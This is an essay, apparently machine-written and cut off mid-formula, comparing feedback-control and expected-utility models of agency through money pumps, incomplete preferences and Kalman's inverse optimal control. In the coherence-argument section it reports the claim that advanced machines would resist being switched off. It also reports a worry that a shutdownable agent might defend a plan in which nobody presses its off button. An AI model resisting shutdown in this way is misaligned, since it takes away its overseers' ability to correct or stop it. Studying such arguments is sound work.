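# Layered feedback control and expected-utility maximisation as models of agency

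## The two models, and what it would mean for one to be better

An agent, in the broad sense common to philosophy, psychology and artificial intelligence, is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People, rats and chess programs are the usual examples, while thermostats and bacteria are disputed. There are two competing models of what such a system is. The layered control model, which comes from engineering and physiology, describes an agent as a stack of feedback loops. Each loop senses a variable, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the difference, and slower loops set the targets of faster ones. The expected-utility model, which comes from economics and statistics, describes an agent as having beliefs about the world and a single scale of value for outcomes. The agent picks the option with the highest value on average, given those beliefs. People who ask which model is better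 often mean different things by "better".

### Feedback loops, and loops above loops

Take a heated room. Let x be the temperature that the thermostat senses and d the temperature the room would fall to without heating, which is roughly the temperature outdoors. Let o be the number of degrees that the heater adds. Then

x = o + d

The thermostat makes o depend on x. The temperature on the dial, r, is the loop's reference (or set point). The gap r − x is the error, and the gain, G, is how much output the loop produces per unit of error:

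o = G(r − x)

The output changes the temperature and the temperature changes the output, so the two equations have to hold together. Putting the second into the first gives x = G·r − G·x + d, and therefore

x = (G·r + d) / (1 + G)

With the dial at 20, an outdoor temperature d of −10 and a gain of 50, the room temperature x is 990/51, or about 19.4, and the heater is adding 29.4 degrees. If d rises to +10, the heater adds 9.8 degrees and the room settles at 19.8. A swing of 20 degrees outdoors therefore moves the room by 0.4, even though the thermostat senses only x. A heater that ignored x and always added 20 degrees would leave the room at 10 when d is −10 and at 30 when d is +10.

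The disturbance contributes d/(1 + G) to the final temperature, so a higher gain reduces its effect. A small error always remains in a loop this simple, because with no error the heater would switch off. An engineer cannot raise the gain indefinitely, because real loops have delays, and a delayed loop with too much gain overshoots and starts to oscillate.

William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, thought that living things work this way throughout. His collected papers, *Living Control Systems* (Powers 1989), include a 1973 article from *Science* with the example of a soldier standing at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift a passive arm to about 30 degrees from the vertical. If the arm moves only one degree, something is opposing the force, and the arm's angle is probably a controlled variable. (On the formula above, letting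 through one thirtieth of a disturbance corresponds to a gain of 29.) The same test can be used on other organisms and variables. An experimenter guesses what the organism is controlling, disturbs it gently, and checks whether it moves far less than physics alone predicts. Later experiments on tracking and catching grew out of this test.

Now somebody orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. The arm's angle changes steadily as the helicopter crosses the sky, yet the arm still resists a quick shove. The arm loop is working as before, but its reference is moving. The natural explanation is layered control, in which a second loop senses the gap between finger and helicopter and sets the arm loop's reference. If the arm loop has a gain of 50, the formula gives x = 0.98r + 0.02d, so the arm goes almost exactly where the upper loop sets it, and only about a fiftieth of any gust or shove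 affects the arm's angle. The upper loop therefore has much less to do, and it needs no information about muscle forces.

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), Powers tried to model a whole person using such loops. Each loop varies its movements to control a perception, meaning a sensed quantity, which is why the theory is called perceptual control theory. He arranged the loops in nine orders. About 800 first-order loops control the intensity of signals from the muscles. Second-order loops control sensations, which are combinations of intensities, such as warmth or the taste of steak. The next three orders control configurations (a posture, an object), transitions (motion) and sequences (walking). The top four control relationships, programs, principles such as honesty, and "system concepts" such as physics or the Los Angeles Dodgers.

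The upper part of the hierarchy is much shakier than the lower. Powers gives each of the first five orders its own chapter but covers the remaining four in one. In *Behaving Man*, a largely sympathetic review, Lindsay (1974) found "a sharp break in credibility at about level 6", and noticed that by orders eight and nine the account no longer mentioned neural signals and comparators. Even for the lower five, he wanted to see someone build a walking robot from the blueprint. He was harshest about learning. Powers proposed that the hierarchy reorganises itself at random until a few critical variables, such as hunger and pain, stay within bounds. Lindsay thought this nearly empty, given how many ways there are to wire up 10¹¹ neurons. So the theory is weakest on where the highest references come from, and a person's ultimate goals would have to be among those references.

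The single loop predates Powers. Norbert Wiener had made it the centrepiece of *Cybernetics* (1948), and W. Ross Ashby had applied similar ideas to the brain in *Design for a Brain* (1952). *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, an article on how to evaluate psychological therapies, credits Powers with extending the loop to all behaviour and with placing the reference inside the organism, whereas a human operator set it in earlier servomechanisms. Powers also disagreed with Ashby about goals. For Ashby, a goal was a state that behaviour tends towards over time. Powers replied that a good control system, watched on a suitable time scale, is hardly ever away from its goal, so "goal-maintaining" describes it better than "goal-seeking".

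His opponents were behaviourists, who treated behaviour as a set of responses caused by stimuli. He countered with the example of a rat trained to press a lever when a light comes on. The rat moves right if it starts to the left of the lever and left if it starts to the right, so opposite movements follow the same light and achieve the same result. This is a strong argument against fixed stimulus-response links, but it doesn't count against expected utility at all, because a rat that valued lever-presses and chose the best way to get one would do the same.

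### Beliefs, utilities and one rule

The rival model starts from choice. An agent faces some options, each of which may lead to various outcomes. Its beliefs are probabilities: how likely each outcome is under each option. Its utility function gives every outcome one number. The expected utility of an option a is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities,

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

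and the rule is to take the option for which this is highest.

Suppose option A is £40 for certain and option B is a fair coin toss for £100 or nothing. Let the agent's utility be the square root of the money, so that £100 is worth 10, £40 is worth 6.3 and nothing is worth 0. A's expected utility is 6.3 and B's is 5, so the agent takes A, even though B pays £50 on average. If the agent comes to believe it has a 70% chance of winning the toss, B's expected utility rises to 7 and it switches. An agent whose utility is the amount of money would take B even with a fair coin. An observer who sees only the choice of A therefore can't tell whether the agent is cautious about money or thinks the coin is biased against it.

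Doubling every utility, or adding five to each, doesn't change an expected-utility maximiser's choices. But it must value warmth, money and honesty on a single scale, so they all trade off at definite rates. When heating a room, it would weigh comfort against the fuel bill, taking the forecast into account, and may well settle on 17 degrees. A thermostat set to 20 would keep the room at or near 20 until somebody or something changed the setting.

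John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the expected-utility model its modern foundation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that an agent whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. They took the probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both the probabilities and the utility function from preferences.

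For an agent that acts over time, the options are policies, which are complete rules that map what the agent has observed to what it does. Global optimisation means finding the best policy for the whole problem at once, a task that quickly becomes unmanageable. An agent that receives one yes-or-no observation before each of ten two-way choices has 2,046 possible observation histories and therefore 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, too many for any physical agent to check one by one. A defender of expected utility can treat the best policy as an ideal against which to measure real agents, while a defender of layered control can treat finding it as the problem that the layers solve approximately.

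### Control accounts of agency today

Alex Flint's essay *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, in a way that makes the world tend towards a target configuration across many environments. A car with every turn hardcoded does not qualify, because it works on only one known road. A thermostat does qualify, as does a self-driving car that simulates many plans, follows the best one for a moment and then observes its surroundings again. Flint counts the self-driving car as a feedback loop with another inside it, because the search for a plan also converges on a target.

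For Flint, beliefs are a by-product of splitting perception from planning. They are whatever passes from one half to the other. A self-driving car could in principle search jointly over explanations of its sensor data and plans of action, but with a thousand of each it would have to evaluate a million pairs, repeating the demanding perceptual work many times. Splitting perception from planning avoids this. As far as anyone knows, a tree has no such split and does no search, yet it adapts robustly to shade, injury and shifting water. On this view, the believing, choosing agent of decision theory is a special case of a feedback system. However, a decision theorist can claim the same car as an example, since decision theory prescribes scoring plans and taking the best. Calling the search a feedback loop also stretches the term some way beyond a sensor and a reference.

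The comparative psychologist Michael Tomasello argued in *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) that evolution cannot prepare an organism for every contingency, and so produces some organisms that are feedback control systems, which pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the situation at hand, and monitor the execution. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he described a series of distinct, increasingly complex architectures on the line to humans. In his account, mammals, for instance, have an executive tier that simulates possible actions before the animal takes one. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* accepts the idea of levels but disputes Tomasello's choice of reptiles as the simplest agents, because many fish and invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. The phrase "how best" matters most for the comparison with expected utility,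 because Tomasello's loop includes a decision that the feedback structure alone does not determine.

*Agency* (2024), an article in the *Journal of General Psychology*, describes nested control systems that run from the muscle spindles through reflexes and learned actions up to a "Self", the brain's model of the agent. Higher modules set the goals of lower ones. An action moves to a lower level when it becomes habitual and back up when circumstances change unexpectedly. The Self reconsiders ends and means by simulating plans, and the simulated results feel good or bad. These feelings function much like utility, at the top of a structure made of set points.

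The loosest of these accounts drops the reference. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea hold that an entity pursues a goal when it returns to its course after being disturbed (persistence) and finds that course from many starting points (plasticity), always guided by a larger surrounding structure, or "field". A dung beetle, for example, uses the polarised light of the sky to walk straight away from the dung pile, and gets lost when experimenters fit it with a head shield. On this view, an entity has more agency when more of the guiding structure lies inside it. Babcock and McShea welcome the odd results. A hurricane has a little agency, because its rotation directs its own eye wall. A bacterium has more agency when it wanders aimlessly than when it follows a food gradient, even though it starves when it wanders. "Control" here means only that changes in one thing reliably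 show up in another, which is a much weaker condition than a loop that corrects an error, so support for their view is not necessarily support for Powers's.

Some writers treat expected value and feedback as parts of one system instead of choosing between the two models. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of capacities, including assigning expected values to available behaviours, using those values to select a behaviour, and learning from the difference between expected and actual results. A sponge larva scores low on this profile and a person scores high.

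### Prediction, mechanism and standard

If one system can contain both, a comparison of the two models should specify what would make one better. One model could be better than the other in at least three ways. It could predict more accurately what an agent will do. A model that predicts well without making any claim about the agent's internal workings is an as-if model. It could also describe the process that produces the behaviour, or provide the standard for what it would be for the agent to act well.

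Two models of a thermostat can predict the same behaviour but describe different mechanisms. An imaginary maximiser with the utility function −(r − x)² − o²/G, which penalises both discomfort and heating, has its best output at o = G(r − x). The feedback loop settles at the same output, so data on settled temperatures can't distinguish the two. Their mechanisms may still be quite different, because a maximiser that calculated its answer in a single step would need the outdoor temperature as an input, and the loop does not.

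With enough freedom to choose utilities after the fact, an expected-utility model can fit nearly any record of choices, and so can a control model with freely chosen references and gains. Their predictions therefore have to be tested under new conditions. The fair test is to fix those quantities using one set of data and then forecast another, ideally one for which the models make different predictions. For example, a test could change the price of fuel and measure whether the temperature changes.

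The useful evidence about mechanism comes from intervening on the parts. The beetle's head shield is one such intervention, because it shows which information the animal steers by. Powers's push on the soldier's arm can reveal that the arm's angle is under control, but it can't show which model describes the mechanism, because a soldier who calculated the best response to each push would also resist. To decide between the models, one would want to find a signal that carries the reference, alter it, and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

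Feedback in the body looks messy where physiologists have studied it closely. In *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback*, a reply to a series of blog posts that made feedback loops into a general theory of the brain, Byrnes describes certain hunger neurons in the hypothalamus. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, and hormones from the full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their outputs affect pain tolerance and heat production as well as eating. This is certainly feedback, but Byrnes finds no clean set point or comparator in it. He also points out that people sometimes skip a drink to avoid needing a toilet later, even though the bladder's error is zero at the time. He takes this to favour a learned value function, which scores expected consequences. A defender of layered control could answer that some higher loop controls a predicted quantity instead of a current one.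 That seems fair, but such a loop needs a model of the future, which makes it much more like the planner it was supposed to replace.

Observing agents is not enough to show which model is the better standard for how they should act. If people break the rule of expected utility every day, the rule may describe them poorly but could still be correct advice. Judging it as a standard also requires arguments about what consistency demands, which the axioms address, and results on how well any agent could do with limited time, information and computing power. Neither model determines which goals an agent should have. Expected-utility theory accepts any consistent utility function, however unpleasant, and a feedback loop will hold a ruinous reference value as steadily as a sensible one.

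## Axioms and money pumps: the case for maximising expected utility

The main argument for treating expected utility as the standard of good choice starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which rests on four axioms about preferences. Later writers argued that an agent that violates the axioms can end up paying for things it could have kept for free. Nobody disputes the theorem's proof, but these money-pump arguments are more doubtful, especially for agents that cannot compare some of their options.

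### The axioms and what follows from them

The axioms apply to preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between them when both hold. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

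- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both).
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. In symbols, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 with pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
- Independence: diluting two lotteries with the same third one preserves a strict preference. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

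Continuity is the least familiar of these axioms. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one and prefers one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. This person violates continuity because they do not prefer any gamble between two bars and death to one bar.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y. The proof constructs u from the agent's preferences. If there is a best outcome and a worst one, they get utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and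 the worst otherwise. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one such p. For example, if the best outcome is £100 and the worst is nothing, £40 has a utility of 0.63 for an agent that is indifferent between £40 for certain and a 63% chance of £100. Independence then allows us to replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst. This reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility.

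The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Saying that one agent's utility is twice another's is therefore meaningless.

Savage's agent doesn't know the odds, and chooses among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. In an example from Thoma, somebody is deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. Savage used a longer list of axioms, about preferences among such acts. These preferences can reveal probabilities. Suppose the agent can bet on the boat being seaworthy or on a fair coin landing heads, and would win the same prize either way. If it prefers the bet on the boat, it thinks the boat is more likely than not to be seaworthy. Comparisons with other known odds then narrow the probability down to one number.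 Because the prize is the same in both bets, its utility doesn't affect the choice. This let Savage separate an agent's beliefs from its values, which a single ordinary choice can't do.

### Paying to go in circles

Neither theorem gives any reason to obey the axioms, but money-pump arguments are supposed to. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, about a person who prefers San Jose (A) to Oakland (B), Oakland to San Francisco (C), and San Francisco to San Jose, so that A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Suppose the person would pay a $1 taxi fare to satisfy each preference. Starting in San Jose with $100, they pay $1 to go to San Francisco, $1 to go to Oakland and $1 to return to San Jose. They now have $97 and are just as willing to make the trip again.

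Ordinary preferences could lead people into a cycle like this. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But the drinker likes sweet coffee and can taste that three lumps are sweeter than one. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

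The simple pump is known to fail when the passenger knows about all three rides in advance. They will realise that going to Oakland means ending up back in San Jose with less money. They would rather stay in San Francisco, so they pay one fare and stop. Gustafsson avoids this problem by changing the order of the offers. The agent is in San Jose, and an exploiter first asks for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, he will offer a free ride to Oakland, and if it refuses that as well, a free ride to San Francisco. Working backwards, the agent sees that it would accept the ride to San Francisco, so turning down Oakland would mean San Francisco, and it prefers Oakland. Keeping its dollar now would therefore mean Oakland, and it prefers San Jose, even at a cost of $1. So its foresight leads it to pay, although it could have stayed in San Jose for free by refusing every offer.

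A similar argument supports independence. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. (Experimenters have found many people who break the axiom in much this way.) Each option in the second pair gives a two-in-three chance of the corresponding option in the first pair and otherwise nothing, so independence requires the preference to stay the same. Suppose this person holds a ticket that has a two-in-three chance of becoming the coin toss and is otherwise worthless. An exploiter asks for $1 to leave them alone. If they refuse and the ticket becomes the coin toss, he will offer $1 million for it, and they know they would accept. Refusing to pay the $1 would therefore give them a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They would rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million,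 even after losing a dollar, so they pay.

This person could avoid the loss by resolving in advance to refuse both offers and then doing so. Gustafsson objects that once the million dollars is available, the person prefers it to the coin toss, and it is irrational to turn down what one prefers all things considered. He relies on Decision-Tree Separability, his name for the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. The principle is plausible in this case but much more contentious when an agent has no preference either way.

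Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity uses only something close to a money pump. The person with the candy bars would pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of death, even one in a trillion trillion. An exploiter could therefore collect that sum and give up only the tiny amount needed to remove the risk.

Gustafsson's argument doesn't require exploiters to be common. It requires only that in some possible situation an agent's preferences would force it to pay for what it could have had for free. Someone with cyclic preferences might never lose money because of them, but Gustafsson argues that such preferences are irrational everywhere, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on its luck in whom it meets.

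### Turning a standard into a prediction

Writers on AI have used the same arguments to predict how advanced machines will behave. Omohundro argued in 2007 that a system which avoids wasting resources must behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case at more length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), where he compared the relevant theorems to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". The argument is that an agent that doesn't behave like a maximiser will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Sufficiently advanced agents won't do that, the argument goes, so they will behave like maximisers. Many people inferred that such machines would pursue goals single-mindedly and resist being switched off.

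Rohin Shah rejected this last inference in his essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the history that takes place and 0 to every other. The passenger circling San Francisco Bay, for example, may value the taxi rides themselves. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point and concludes that coherence is compatible with any observed behaviour. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments still point to a pressure towards goal-directedness. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how agents change over time, which the axioms alone can't establish.

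Shah's point also makes the axioms hard to apply as a standard. If "San Jose after a ride round the bay" is a different outcome from "San Jose", the passenger's preferences are not cyclic. The axioms rule nothing out until somebody decides which outcomes count as the same. Gustafsson proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when it would be irrational to care about the difference, and he argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory. That is a significant concession, because expected utility was supposed to be attractive for leaving the agent free to value whatever it liked.

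The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examined the theorems usually cited and found none showing that every agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems connect axioms to utility functions and do not concern losses. "Dutch book" theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they only constrain beliefs. For example, someone who is 60% sure it will rain and 60% sure it won't would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

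The complete class theorem comes closer, showing that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

A critic in the comments replied with a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, where a negative price means that it would want compensation. If it can't lose money on any round trip, and it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, then it must want compensation for moving from 3 back to 1. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. The critic had already conceded that the set-up might assume completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. By the end they agreed about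 the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had merely left out an assumption.

A theorem in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) about Bruno de Finetti's notion of coherence has a similar limitation. Given a rich enough set of gambles, an agent's preferences are safe from a uniform loss if and only if they follow a price function that is a mathematical expectation. This does get from avoiding losses to maximising an expectation, but it assumes a scale of value and the ability to compare everything, because the gambles pay out in numbers and each has a price.

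### Options an agent cannot compare

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, which completeness forbids, by how the agent responds to small improvements. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be just as undecided when the egg comes with an extra dollar. An agent with two options has to do something, but its choice alone doesn't show that it has a preference or is indifferent. A stack of feedback loops could easily have preferential gaps, because separate loops for warmth and for hunger need not contain any rate of exchange between the two.

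According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality does not require completeness, though most decision theorists think an agent should be able to extend its preferences into a complete and coherent set. Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that without completeness, the other standard axioms, suitably strengthened, yield a set of probability and utility pairs instead of a single pair. The agent has a definite preference when all the pairs agree.

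In the obvious money pump, A is the egg, B is the album and A− is the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A− but can't compare B with either. It starts with A and may as well swap it for B, and then B for A−. It has lost a dollar without acting against its preferences, though nothing forced it to make either swap.

Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding the agent to choose any option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent may keep B but may not take A−. If the agent has foresight and transitive strict preferences, the rule never requires it to choose against its preferences. Suppose the agent has passed up A and faces only B and C, and the rule forbids B because A ≻ B. Taking C would go against the agent's preferences only if B ≻ C. But then A ≻ C by transitivity, so both remaining options are worse than A, and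 an agent with foresight would have kept A.

In Gustafsson's more elaborate pump, the agent starts with the egg and knows that it will receive up to four offers, in this order: the egg less $1, the egg less $2, the album, and the album less $1. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. At the last offer, the agent could either accept the album less $1 or keep the egg. It should therefore accept the full album at the third offer, since going on risks something worse and promises nothing better. This makes the second offer a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again the agent could choose either. To avoid the risk of losing $2, it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg that it already had.

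An agent that follows Thornley's rule is not harmed by this. It would never take the album less $1 after turning down the album, or the egg less $2 after turning down the egg less $1. If it refuses to pay, it ends up with the egg or the album, and neither is worse than the egg less $1.

Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, on which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that requiring agents to follow this rule would block his argument for completeness, and that the rule never makes them choose against their preferences. But he objects that departing from the plan wouldn't be irrational. By the time the agent is offered the album less $1, the full album is no longer available, and regretting its loss is like worrying about a sunk cost. He also holds that his argument for playing safe applies even to an agent that is certain how it will break later ties.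 That is hard to accept, because an agent that knows it will keep the egg has no reason to pay a dollar to guard against its own later choices. And even if rationality permits departing from the plan, a machine built never to do so wouldn't lose the dollar, so his argument for completeness gives little support to the prediction that advanced machines will have complete preferences.

John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences, using the example of an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he reversed his position and argued with David Lorell that such preferences do imply a dominated strategy. A commenter replied that this holds only for a short-sighted veto rule, under which an agent refuses any swap that looks worse on even one of its several utility functions. If the agent could trade the egg for the album and later the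 album for the egg plus a dollar, the veto would block the first swap and the agent would miss the dollar. An agent that planned ahead could make both swaps.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal defence of preferences with gaps. Among the plans that are acceptable at the moment of choice, Petersen's agent may pick any that was not strictly worse than another of them earlier on. Petersen proves that an agent which applies this rule while reasoning backwards never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, provided that its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Neither this proof nor Thornley's covers an agent with both gaps and such cycles. This limit matters because *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found failures of completeness and transitivity together in its choice data. The paper notes that nobody has yet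 tested a model which allows for both.

One commenter on Petersen's article questioned whether an agent that follows such a rule still has incomplete preferences, arguing that it picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answers with a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but going to the water would have been just as acceptable at the outset. If options turn up that the agent hadn't foreseen, the rule can force some choices between things the agent can't compare. Petersen proves a limit on how far this goes, and some choices always remain arbitrary.

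The commenter has a point about a single run. Someone who swaps the egg for the album and then refuses the egg less a dollar behaves just like someone who values the album at least as much as the egg. But over many fresh starts, an agent with a gap will sometimes take the album over the egg plus a dollar, and at other times take the egg alone over the album. No single utility function allows both, because the album would have to be worth at least as much as the egg plus a dollar and no more than the egg. But an agent that drew a new utility function at random for each run could produce the same record, so the answer depends partly on whether one is describing a run or the agent's standing dispositions.

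The distinction matters in practice for machines that people may want to switch off. The agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* are designed to have no preference between shorter and longer trajectories, so that they have no reason to resist being switched off. The commenter worried that such an agent might choose a plan at the start in which nobody presses the off button, and then defend that plan as firmly as any maximiser would.

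### Mechanism and the price of consistency

Even if all these arguments succeeded, an engineer would learn very little from them about how to build an agent. Savage's theorem would assign the same utility function to a planner, a lookup table and a stack of feedback loops that all made the same choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the theorem's probabilities and utilities need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that another formula might fit the same preferences and describe its psychology better. The notes add that expected utility still seems the best explanation of such preferences. It would be a mistake to infer the same about a thermostat, even though an imaginary maximiser can match its settled output.

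The axioms also leave out the time and computation needed to form preferences. Gustafsson considers the objection that no limited mind could rank every pair of options. He replies that completeness requires only a procedure that can rank any pair on request, much as a calculator can work out any sum without storing a list of sums. But addition takes little computation, while the number of policies to rank soon becomes astronomical. If the procedure can't finish before the agent has to act, the agent's preferences are incomplete in practice.

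Fixing inconsistent preferences can cost more than keeping them. If finding and repairing the taxi passenger's preference cycle takes $5 worth of computing, and the passenger would be led around it at most once, losing $3, they are better off keeping it. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson, who never claimed that consistent preferences are useful.

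## Theorems that redescribe controllers as maximisers

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function can represent them. Other results concern whether the behaviour of an existing system, such as a thermostat, maximises some utility function. If any utility function is allowed, one always exists, so finding it reveals nothing about the system. The useful results restrict the allowed utility functions enough that some controllers maximise none of them.

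### A utility function for anything

Shah's trivial utility function gives 1 to whatever happens and 0 to everything else. A version for policies gives 1 whenever the agent does what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. This version fits a thermostat, a thermostat with its wires crossed, and a rock, whose policy is to do nothing. But it only restates the policy. Writing it down requires already knowing what the agent does in every situation, so it can't be used to predict what the agent will do in a new one.

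This works because the utility depends on both the agent's situation and its action. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* examines utilities that may depend on less. It draws a boundary around the agent and distinguishes environmental states, observations, the agent's internal states and its actions. Observations change the internal state, the internal state determines the action, and the action changes the environment. If utility may depend on internal states and actions together, the trivial construction fits every decision rule.

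If utility may depend only on actions, one action is best, and an agent whose options stay the same should repeat it for ever. A thermostat that sometimes heats and sometimes doesn't is therefore not maximising a utility function of this kind. For utility over environmental states, the essay imagines a world that consists of a single switch. An agent that flips the switch at every step can't be maximising a fixed utility over its positions, because it would leave the switch in whichever position it valued more. (Exact ties are an exception, since every policy is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything.)

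These restrictions still leave a lot of freedom. In the essay's example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation. The natural explanation is that she cares about the world and not just about her experiences. But a utility function over observations also fits if she intensely dislikes observing herself enter the simulation. The essay suggests choosing the simpler description, which works for Alice but is less decisive for a thermostat. A thermostat's sensor readings and internal states correspond one to one, so utility over either is equally simple. Utility over the temperature of the room fits less well, because the thermostat responds only to the air around its sensor. A candle held under the sensor could make the thermostat let the room go cold. Even then, an agent that valued a warm room but didn't know about the candle would make the same mistake. The essay therefore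 treats the type of an agent's utility function as a fact about how the agent models the world, one that usually can't be determined from its behaviour.

### When a linear controller is optimal

Control engineers usually restrict the cost to a particular formula. In optimal control, they start with a cost and work out the feedback law that minimises it. In *When is a linear control system optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman studied the inverse problem of determining whether a given feedback law minimises any cost of a standard kind.

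Let x be a system's deviation from its reference and u the controller's output, and suppose that

dx/dt = x + u

Without control, any deviation grows exponentially, much as a broom balanced on its handle falls faster the further it tips. The feedback law u = −kx changes the equation to dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so the deviation shrinks whenever the gain k is above 1. The standard cost function is the integral of q·x² + u² over all future time. It penalises both deviation and effort, and q sets the weight of the first relative to the second.

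To find the q that matches a given k, note that x² changes at the rate 2x(x + u). It follows that

(k² − 2k)·x² + u² = (u + kx)² − k·d(x²)/dt

When q = k² − 2k, the left-hand side is the cost at each moment, and the total cost for any controller that brings x to zero is k·x(0)² plus the integral of (u + kx)². The starting point fixes the first term. The integral is zero if u = −kx and positive for any other output, so the law u = −kx is optimal. For example, a gain of 3 is optimal when q = 3.

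A gain of 1.5 would need q = −0.75, which means the cost function would reward deviation. Conversely, every positive q has exactly one optimal gain, k = 1 + √(1 + q), which is always above 2. Gains between 1 and 2 stabilise the system but are not optimal for any non-negative q. A gain of 2 corresponds to q = 0. Deviation then adds nothing to the cost, so doing nothing minimises it, and the gain of 2 is optimal only among controllers that must bring x back to zero.

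The totals for a system that starts at x = 1 show what is wrong with the low gains:

| Gain k | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort | Matching q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 3.125 | 15 |

A gain of 1.5 leaves more total deviation than a gain of 2 and also uses more total effort, because it corrects the deviation so slowly that the controller has to keep pushing for longer. It is therefore dominated, however deviation and effort are weighted. Above 2, raising the gain reduces deviation but takes more effort, and q is the relative weight on deviation at which that tradeoff is worthwhile.

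This depends on penalising deviation and effort separately. If the cost could also contain a term in x·u, it could be (u + kx)², which is the trivial utility function again. That cost is zero exactly when u = −kx, so it fits every gain k, including gains that make the system unstable.

Kalman's theorem covers systems with many state variables, and it uses a quantity called the return difference. Imagine cutting the loop where u enters the system, feeding in a wave of some frequency and subtracting what comes back round the loop from what went in. For the thermostat, where the temperature has settled, the result is 1 + G times the input, and 1 + G is also the number by which the loop divides a disturbance. In the example here, the size of the return difference F depends on the frequency ω:

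|F|² = (ω² + (k − 1)²) / (ω² + 1) = 1 + (k² − 2k) / (ω² + 1)

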